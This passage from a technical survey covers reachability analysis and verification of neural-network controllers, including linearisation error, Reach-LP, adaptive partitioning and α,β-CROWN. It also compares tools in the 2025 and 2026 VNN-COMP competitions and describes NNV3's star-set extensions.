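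A star can store the remainder as a new coefficient β that ranges from −r²/2 to r²/2. The sine then becomes sin θ₀ + cos θ₀ (θ − θ₀) + β, which is affine in the coefficients, so the next step can proceed as it would for a linear plant. Each nonlinear term adds one such coefficient per step.

Halving the radius of a box of initial states divides the linearisation error by four but the worst ReLU error only by two. For a system with four state variables, reducing the linearisation error by a factor of four therefore takes 16 boxes, while the same reduction in the worst ReLU error takes 256.

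The actual error also depends on where the set lies. For r = 0.4, the tangent to the sine is off by up to 0.079 around θ₀ = π/2, where the curve bends most, but only by up to 0.011 around θ₀ = 0, where it is nearly straight. Cuts near π/2 are therefore more useful. If the curve bends in only one direction on the interval, shifting the tangent towards the curve by half the largest error halves that error without a cut.

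The same formula covers controllers with tanh or sigmoid neurons. The largest second derivative is about 0.77 for tanh and 0.096 for the sigmoid.

| Function | Largest error bound for r = 0.4 | For r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| tanh | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0077 | 0.0019 |

Unlike a ReLU neuron, however, a tanh neuron has some error on practically every piece.

In a feedback loop, the square in the remainder can decide whether the computed set grows or shrinks. Suppose the linear part of the loop shrinks every interval by a tenth per step and linearisation adds r²/2, so that the radius changes from r to

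0.9r + r²/2.

From r = 0.4, the radius grows to 0.44, then 0.49, and exceeds 20 after ten steps. From r = 0.2, it stays at 0.2 because the remainder of 0.02 cancels the shrinkage. From r = 0.1, it falls to about 0.053 after ten steps. Splitting the original interval into two pieces therefore stops the growth, but it takes four pieces to make the computed sets shrink. If the linear part expanded the intervals instead, even very small pieces would eventually grow until the remainder dominated.

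Tran and colleagues tested linearisation on a cruise-control system, in which a car must keep a safe distance when the car ahead suddenly brakes. Air friction grows with the square of the speed, which makes the plant nonlinear. The controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds. Between updates, the existing tool CORA linearises the plant over several shorter steps and computes the states as zonotopes, which the star method can use as its next input.

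The car ahead could start at any position between 90 and 110 metres. Tran and colleagues split this range into ten 2-metre pieces and analysed four controllers, each with 20 neurons per hidden layer, over the five seconds after the braking began.

| Hidden layers | Pieces proved safe, out of 10 | Total time for all pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 51 minutes |
| 7 | 7 | 80 minutes |
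| 10 | 5 | 7.7 hours |

All the failures were at the shorter distances. If the whole range had been a single piece, the analysis could have proved at most one of the four controllers safe, and the user would not have known which distances were in doubt for the others. Random simulations found no violation from any position between 70 and 110 metres, so some or all of the undecided pieces may be safe. Smaller pieces might have settled them, but each could take up to an hour to analyse for the largest controller.

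### Reach-LP: many boxes instead of one tight set

For linear plants, splitting the initial set can also make up for a method's looser bounds. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) introduced Reach-LP, which represents sets as boxes, or as polytopes whose faces have fixed directions, instead of as stars. At each step, it substitutes CROWN's upper and lower bounds on the command into the plant's equation, then maximises and minimises the result over the current set.

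In the example with u = −x/2, if CROWN bounded u between −x/2 − e and −x/2 + e, the next state would lie between x/2 − e and x/2 + e. Reach-LP thus accounts for the command's dependence on the state within each step. Like the approximate star scheme, it passes only a simple enclosing set to the next step.

The test system was a double integrator, an object whose position p and speed s respond to a commanded acceleration u:

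pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + sₖ + 0.5uₖ, sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + uₖ.

The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons. The comparison method, Reach-SDP, uses semidefinite programming, which is more general than linear programming and gives tighter bounds but takes longer. The experiment appears in both the conference paper and the later journal paper.

| Method | Time, conference paper | Error | Time, journal paper | Error |
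|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP, whole set | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 boxes | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, whole set | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 boxes | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |

In the conference paper, Reach-LP with 16 boxes was about ten times tighter than Reach-SDP on the whole set and took half the time. (One figure caption swaps these results, giving "10× faster" and "2× tighter".) In the journal paper, it was about 160 times faster and six times tighter. Most of the additional speed came from replacing the LP solver with a formula, because the maximum of an affine function over a box is a simple sum. On the whole set, the formula cut the time from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds and gave the same result.

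Splitting the initial set into 16 boxes reduced Reach-LP's error by a factor of more than 40 in both papers. A four-by-four grid would have reduced the area by a factor of about 16 if the computed widths had fallen only in proportion to the sides of the boxes. The gain was probably larger because a tighter set after one step also makes the network's bounds tighter at the next. The computation time grows only in proportion to the number of boxes.

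In the conference paper, Everett and colleagues also asked whether the system reaches a goal region in five steps while avoiding a forbidden region. Reach-LP could not prove this when it analyzed the initial set as a whole, but it could when they split the set into 16 boxes.

The number of boxes needed to cut every state's range in half doubles with each added state. The journal paper analyses a quadrotor with six states, which would need 64 boxes. Reach-LP took 0.11 seconds on the whole initial set and 1.74 seconds on 16 boxes. The paper also analyses a model of a space station component with 270 states, which took about 25 seconds without splitting the initial set. For such systems, one can instead give the polytope more faces, which tightens the sets and increases the time only in proportion to the number of faces. Reach-LP also works with tanh and sigmoid controllers, because CROWN can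 bound them.

### Working backwards from a target

Tran and colleagues searched for safe speeds by repeated forward runs because they considered backward analysis of such systems generally intractable. One obstacle is that a ReLU output of zero could have come from any negative input. Everett and colleagues avoid this problem in the journal paper by never inverting the network. They first ignore the network and compute a box containing all the states from which some permitted command leads to the target. They then divide this box into cells and bound the network's command on each cell. In each cell, they keep the states from which every command within that cell's bounds leads to the target.

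This gives a set of initial states that are certain to reach the target, although it can omit others that would reach it. Loose bounds make the set smaller, because the requirement must then hold for commands the network never outputs. If a cell is too large, it may contain no states that qualify. On the double integrator, a 2 × 2 grid left clear gaps in the computed set, and finer grids of up to 16 × 16 filled in much more of the set.

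### Cutting again during the run

Boxes that start small may grow, so one can also cut them later. In the example with u = −x/2, analysing state and command separately without cuts gives a bound of 2.25 after two steps. Cutting the interval in half at the start lowers the bound to 1.25, while cutting it after the first step lowers it only to 1.5. A late cut can't remove error already in the set, because the two halves together still cover the same states. But it takes less computation, since the first step needs only one analysis instead of two.

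The method in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) avoids part of this loss by going back one step before it splits. It uses boxes instead of stars and also handles nonlinear plants. It follows each box through the first part of the next control interval and uses the box's growth to estimate its width at the end. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, the method returns to the start of the interval and halves every side of the box, which gives four boxes for a system with two states and 16 for a system with four.

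They derive a bound on the error that explains when this helps. Without outside disturbances, the distance at time t between the edges of a computed box and any true trajectory inside it is at most

e^(ct)·w + L·E·(e^(ct) − 1)/c,

where w is the largest such distance at the start, E is the largest error in the network's bounds, and L measures how strongly the command affects the plant. The rate c describes how fast the computed boxes expand. If c is positive, both terms grow exponentially, so it makes sense to cut boxes in the places and at the times where c is largest. If c is negative, the first term fades away and the second stays below L·E/|c|, so the initial cuts matter less and less. The boxes can expand even when the true states converge, as they did in the example with u = −x/2. (The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at separate steps.)

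Cutting a box reduces w directly, but reducing E requires a new analysis of the network, which usually takes up most of the running time. The method therefore lets the user limit both how often a box may be cut and how many of those cuts trigger a new analysis. It can reuse the affine bounds computed for a box on the smaller boxes cut from it, because those bounds hold on every part of the original box.

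Harapanahalli and colleagues compared several methods on the double integrator over five steps, starting from positions between 2.5 and 3 and velocities between −0.25 and 0.25. The controller had hidden layers of ten and five ReLU neurons. All the methods in the table use boxes in this test, and the table gives the area of the final set each one computed.

| Method | Time | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cuts during the run | 0.833 s | 0.0075 |
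| The same method with a uniform initial grid | 1.466 s | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP with a uniform initial grid | 3.149 s | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP with cuts guided by simulation | 2.164 s | 0.088 |

The adaptive method took about a quarter of the time of Reach-LP with a uniform grid, and the area it computed was 25 percent smaller. Much of this advantage comes from reusing network bounds. The uniform version of the method also reuses them and was twice as fast as Reach-LP. It could use up to 4,096 boxes but needed at most 16 network analyses per step. Cutting during the run reduced the time by a further 43 percent and the area by 17 percent.

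The paper lists the Reach-LP grid as having 16 initial partitions, but this probably means 16 along each axis, or 256 boxes. Reach-LP took about 15 times as long with a setting of 16 as with a setting of 4. Running time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of boxes, so if the settings were total counts, it should have taken only about four times as long.

The second test used a four-state vehicle with nonlinear dynamics. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steered it for 1.25 seconds. The table compares a uniform initial grid with adaptive cuts for two limits on box width in the position coordinates. Each box could be cut at most twice, which allows up to 256 boxes.

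| Cuts | Time, up to 16 network analyses per step | Volume | Time, up to 256 per step | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, at the start | 1.851 s | 1.988 | 4.274 s | 0.803 |
| Adaptive, limit 0.2 | 1.583 s | 1.689 | 3.332 s | 0.787 |
| Adaptive, limit 0.25 | 1.243 s | 1.846 | 2.636 s | 0.986 |

Adaptive cuts reduced the running time by 14 to 38 percent. With a limit of 0.2 they also made the final set smaller, but with the looser limit and 256 analyses its volume was 23 percent larger than with the uniform grid. Analysing the network on the smaller boxes improved accuracy much more than the timing of the cuts did, reducing the volume by about half or more in every row, but it took roughly twice as long.

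## What verifiers split in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Most of the measurements so far come from papers whose authors chose the benchmark, the machine and the rival tools. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) leaves authors less choice, because its organisers run every tool on shared problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the 2025 results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

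### Rules

Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averages about two minutes for ACAS Xu. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 points for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. There is no bonus for finishing early. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up the scores across benchmarks. The main ranking had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible total rose from 1,600 to 2,400.

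Each team picks one of three rented servers that cost the same. In 2026, nnenum and SuperSimple used the type with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU). The other tools in the next table had 32 virtual processors and a GPU.

### What each tool splits

| Place in 2026 | Tool | What it splits | Sets or bounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Inputs or neurons | Linear bounds | 2,344.0 |
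| 2 | vibecheck | Uses branch and bound, type of split not stated | Linear bounds, zonotopes and stars | 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Inputs on small problems, neurons on larger ReLU networks | Zonotopes | 1,813.6 |
| 5 | NNV | Neurons, if looser methods fail | Stars, from relaxed to exact | 1,149.5 |
| 6 | CORA | Inputs and neurons together | Zonotopes | 1,055.5 |
| 8 | n2v | Neurons, in its exact mode | Stars, zonotopes and boxes | 984.5 |
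| 9 | SuperSimple | Nothing | Linear bounds | 665.3 |
| 11 | nnenum | Neurons, if an approximation fails | Stars and zonotopes | 489.3 |

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the only tool here whose description gives a rule for choosing between splitting inputs and splitting neurons. CORA splits both at the same time. It also uses Koller and colleagues' method of shrinking the input set around the unsafe inputs, and it processes many subproblems at once on the GPU.

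NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries relax-star, then a tighter approximation, and finally exact stars where feasible. Its developers at Vanderbilt University also entered n2v, a new version written in Python.

Two members of the nnenum team, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Both nnenum and vibecheck use star sets, but one came second and the other eleventh. Vibecheck's additions include a GPU branch-and-bound solver and linear bounds like those α,β-CROWN uses.

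### Adjustable slopes instead of linear programs

α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, which uses the upper side of the triangle as its upper bound on an unstable neuron. The lower bound r ≥ az is valid for any slope a between 0 and 1, because az is never above ReLU(z). The α in the tool's name stands for these slopes, which are unrelated to the coefficients of a star. The tool adjusts them by gradient ascent, taking small steps meant to raise the lower bound.

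In the two-neuron network, with slopes a₁ and a₂, the lower bound is

y ≥ a₁(x₁ + x₂) + a₂(x₁ − x₂),

whose lowest value on the input square is −2 times the larger slope. If both slopes start at 1/2, the bound is −1. Gradient ascent moves them towards 0, where the bound is 0, the true minimum. For y − x₁, the best slopes are 1/2 each, and the bound is again 0. Adjustable slopes thus prove both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x₁, one at a time, as the triangle does, whereas the fixed lower line r ≥ 0 proved only the first.

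In general, the best slopes give the same bound as an LP over the triangles, if both methods start with the same ranges for the neurons. α,β-CROWN also optimises the ranges of the hidden neurons, so it can give a tighter bound than an LP with fixed ranges.

Linear bounds have no predicate to hold the inequality from a neuron split, so the β part of the method builds it into the bound with a multiplier. Consider the piece of the input square where both neurons are on. There z₁ and z₂ are at least 0 and y = 2x₁, but over the whole square 2x₁ can fall to −2. For any multipliers b₁ and b₂ that are not negative, we can subtract b₁z₁ and b₂z₂ and still have a valid lower bound on the piece:

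y ≥ 2x₁ − b₁(x₁ + x₂) − b₂(x₁ − x₂).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −2 when both multipliers are 0, −1 when both are 1/2, and 0 when both are 1. Gradient ascent can also find these multipliers, while an LP over the star's predicate gives 0 directly.

Gradient ascent needs only matrix operations, which a GPU can carry out for many subproblems at once. It can also stop early, because any permitted slopes and multipliers give a valid bound. An LP solver finds the exact optimum of the relaxation, but a star analysis may need a separate LP for every unstable neuron in every star. However, α,β-CROWN bounds one property at a time and, unlike exact stars, gives neither a reusable reachable set nor the complete set of counterexamples.

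α,β-CROWN adds several other techniques to its splits. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks, the tool can use a mixed-integer program, in which some variables, here the neurons' on and off states, must be whole numbers. In 2025 its team added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a subproblem that are already safe, for both input and neuron splits. The team reports that this cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

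### Three benchmarks

The next table covers ACAS Xu (five inputs, 186 instances), TLLVerifyBench (two inputs, 32 instances) and CIFAR-100 (3,072 inputs, 200 instances). TLLVerifyBench consists of "two-level lattice" networks with up to 67 million parameters. CIFAR-100 is a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Each entry gives the number of properties proved, then the number of counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not enter.

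| Tool | ACAS Xu 2025 | ACAS Xu 2026 | TLL 2025 | TLL 2026 | CIFAR-100 2025 | CIFAR-100 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 15 + 17 | 20 + 12 | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 |
| vibecheck | – | 139 + 47 | – | 20 + 12 | – | 125 + 33 |
| PyRAT | 139 + 46 | 139 + 47 | 15 + 17 | 20 + 12 | 61 + 25 | 88 + 31 |
| NNV | 71 + 39 | 130 + 47 | 0 + 17 | 8 + 12 | 190 + 0 | 93 + 12 |
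| CORA | 137 + 46 | 137 + 47 | 15 + 17 | 19 + 12 | 0 + 10 | none |
| n2v | – | 80 + 38 | – | 0 + 12 | – | 0 + 32 |
| nnenum | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 | 1 + 17 | 3 + 11 | – | – |

On ACAS Xu, both kinds of split are enough to prove every property that holds. nnenum, which splits neurons, proved all 139, and so did PyRAT, which can split inputs on networks of this size. On the first 45 instances in the 2026 results, all of which hold, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per instance, while nnenum took between 1 and 78. PyRAT's GPU may account for part of this difference.

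TLLVerifyBench is much harder for the star tools. In 2026, nnenum, NNV and n2v found almost all the counterexamples but proved only 3, 8 and 0 of the 20 properties that hold. PyRAT proved all 20 and CORA proved 19. With two inputs, even a 100 by 100 grid has only 10,000 boxes, whereas a star analysis has to deal with the unstable neurons of a very large network. This is the best evidence for input cuts in either competition, but it isn't conclusive, because NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall with a search method borrowed from solvers for logical formulas, also proved all 20.

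On CIFAR-100, the input box has far too many dimensions to split, and the tools that optimise linear bounds did best. CORA splits both inputs and neurons, but it proved no properties on this benchmark in either year. The star-set tool n2v found 32 counterexamples but also proved no properties.

α,β-CROWN's proofs on CIFAR-100 rose from 100 in 2025 to 127 in 2026, but the 2026 selection of images may have been easier. NeuralSAT's proofs also rose, from 87 to 104, even though both reports list the same version of it. On TinyImageNet, another image benchmark, α,β-CROWN's proofs rose only from 137 to 139.

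### NNV's 190 proofs

NNV had the highest score on CIFAR-100 in 2025, with 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples. The benchmark had only 200 instances, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 of them, yet the main ranking credited both. Kaulen and colleagues also published a second ranking, which allowed a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. That ranking counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and NNV's score for the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

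One possible explanation is that NNV used its probabilistic mode, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3*, the paper on the tool's latest version. This mode trains a simpler model to approximate the network and uses random samples to estimate how far the two can differ. It then produces a star that, with 99.9 percent confidence, contains the output of a new random input with at least 99.9 percent probability. The mode may therefore miss counterexamples that make up less than a thousandth of the input set.

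If this star doesn't meet the unsafe set, the mode returns the same verdict as a proof would. Tumlin and colleagues demonstrated the mode on three instances of the competition's object-detection benchmark, with 9,230 samples for each. NNV led that benchmark in 2025, with 71 of 72 instances. In 2026, no accepted counterexample contradicted NNV's 93 proofs on CIFAR-100, but some of those proofs may also be probabilistic.

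### What the scores measure besides splitting

Verifiers earn many of their points by finding counterexamples, which often takes no splitting. A common method follows the network's gradient from an input in the box towards a violation. In the main ranking of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, of which 1,182 were counterexamples. n2v found 1,045 counterexamples, more than all but three tools, although it proved only 632 properties.

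SuperSimple never splits, so it can help separate out the effect of splitting. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, built it as a baseline. It searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with adjustable ones. The table compares the number of proofs it found with the most that any tool found.

| Benchmark in 2026 | Inputs | Proved without splitting | Most proved by any tool |
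|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 14 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 161 | 418 |
| CORA (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 25 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 120 | 121 |

LinearizeNN is a test of local linearisation, in which a tool must show that an aircraft controller stays within a given margin of an affine function. On the three benchmarks with few inputs, most of the proofs took more than one pass of linear bounds. On the other two, one pass was almost as good as the best tool. For the CORA images, this may be because splitting is too slow there, since 28 of the 180 instances remained unsolved by α,β-CROWN. (CIFAR-100 can't be used for this comparison, because its proposers removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove.)

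A tool's rank also depends on how many benchmarks it enters. Bright, another GPU tool that uses branch and bound, came seventh with an average score of 91 on the 11 benchmarks it entered. PyRAT came third with an average of about 76 on 24 benchmarks.

nnenum solved 78 percent of the safeNLP instances in 2026, but penalties for 54 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to 2.9. NeuralSAT had 86 wrong answers there, up from none in 2025, although the reports list the same program for both years. The likely reason is that the rules changed in 2026 to require a counterexample to lie exactly within the input set, so a rounding error could make it invalid. If the network's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but could not be used to penalise another tool.

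False proofs are harder to detect, because the organisers penalise one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's result counted as 100 points, so α,β-CROWN received only 61.5.

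On one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 1.9 seconds in 2025 and 9.6 seconds in 2026 on the same type of server. The 2025 version used extra linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's, which the 2026 description doesn't mention.

Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the 2025 report did, that the best tools combine linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. The scores support that combination as a whole but don't show how much each part contributes. A fair test of splitting would change only the splits and keep the bounds, hardware and counterexample search the same.

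### Where NNV3 has taken star sets

Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV3's star methods on 40 ACAS Xu instances, 20 each for φ3 and φ4, with a 900-second time limit. The property is violated in six of the instances.

| Method | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 17 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Approx-star | 19 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Relax-star, factor 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 34 | 0 |

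Approx-star took less than a second on average and proved more instances than the exact method did within the time limit. Relax-star was about half a second faster per instance than approx-star but failed to prove almost all the instances that approx-star had proved. The exact method's 17 timeouts are mostly due to its implementation, since nnenum's exact analysis solved every φ3 and φ4 instance within ten minutes on a laptop in 2020.

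Much of the work on NNV3 extended it to new kinds of problems rather than making splitting faster. Its new sets all keep the usual star form. VolumeStar represents videos or three-dimensional scans instead of vectors. Using VolumeStar on a classifier for four-frame videos of digits, NNV3 proved 7 of 10 cases at each of three disturbance levels, in about 37 seconds per video. GraphStar represents data on a graph, such as the loads and connections in a power grid, and allows uncertainty in the nodes and edges.

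ModelStar lets a network's weights vary, for example because compression rounds them, and it can let the input vary at the same time. If the input is fixed and only one layer's weights vary, that layer receives a fixed vector x, so Wx is an affine function of the uncertain entries of W and a star can represent the layer's output exactly. If a later layer's weights also vary, its output contains products of uncertain weights and uncertain inputs, so the method has to over-approximate. When one layer's weights varied by an amount equivalent to rounding them to eight bits, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 digit images kept their classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13. Varying the weights of a wide layer, or of several layers, adds many coefficients and makes the later LPs slow.

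NNV3 does not yet support attention, the operation at the centre of transformers, though its developers have begun to extend stars to these networks.
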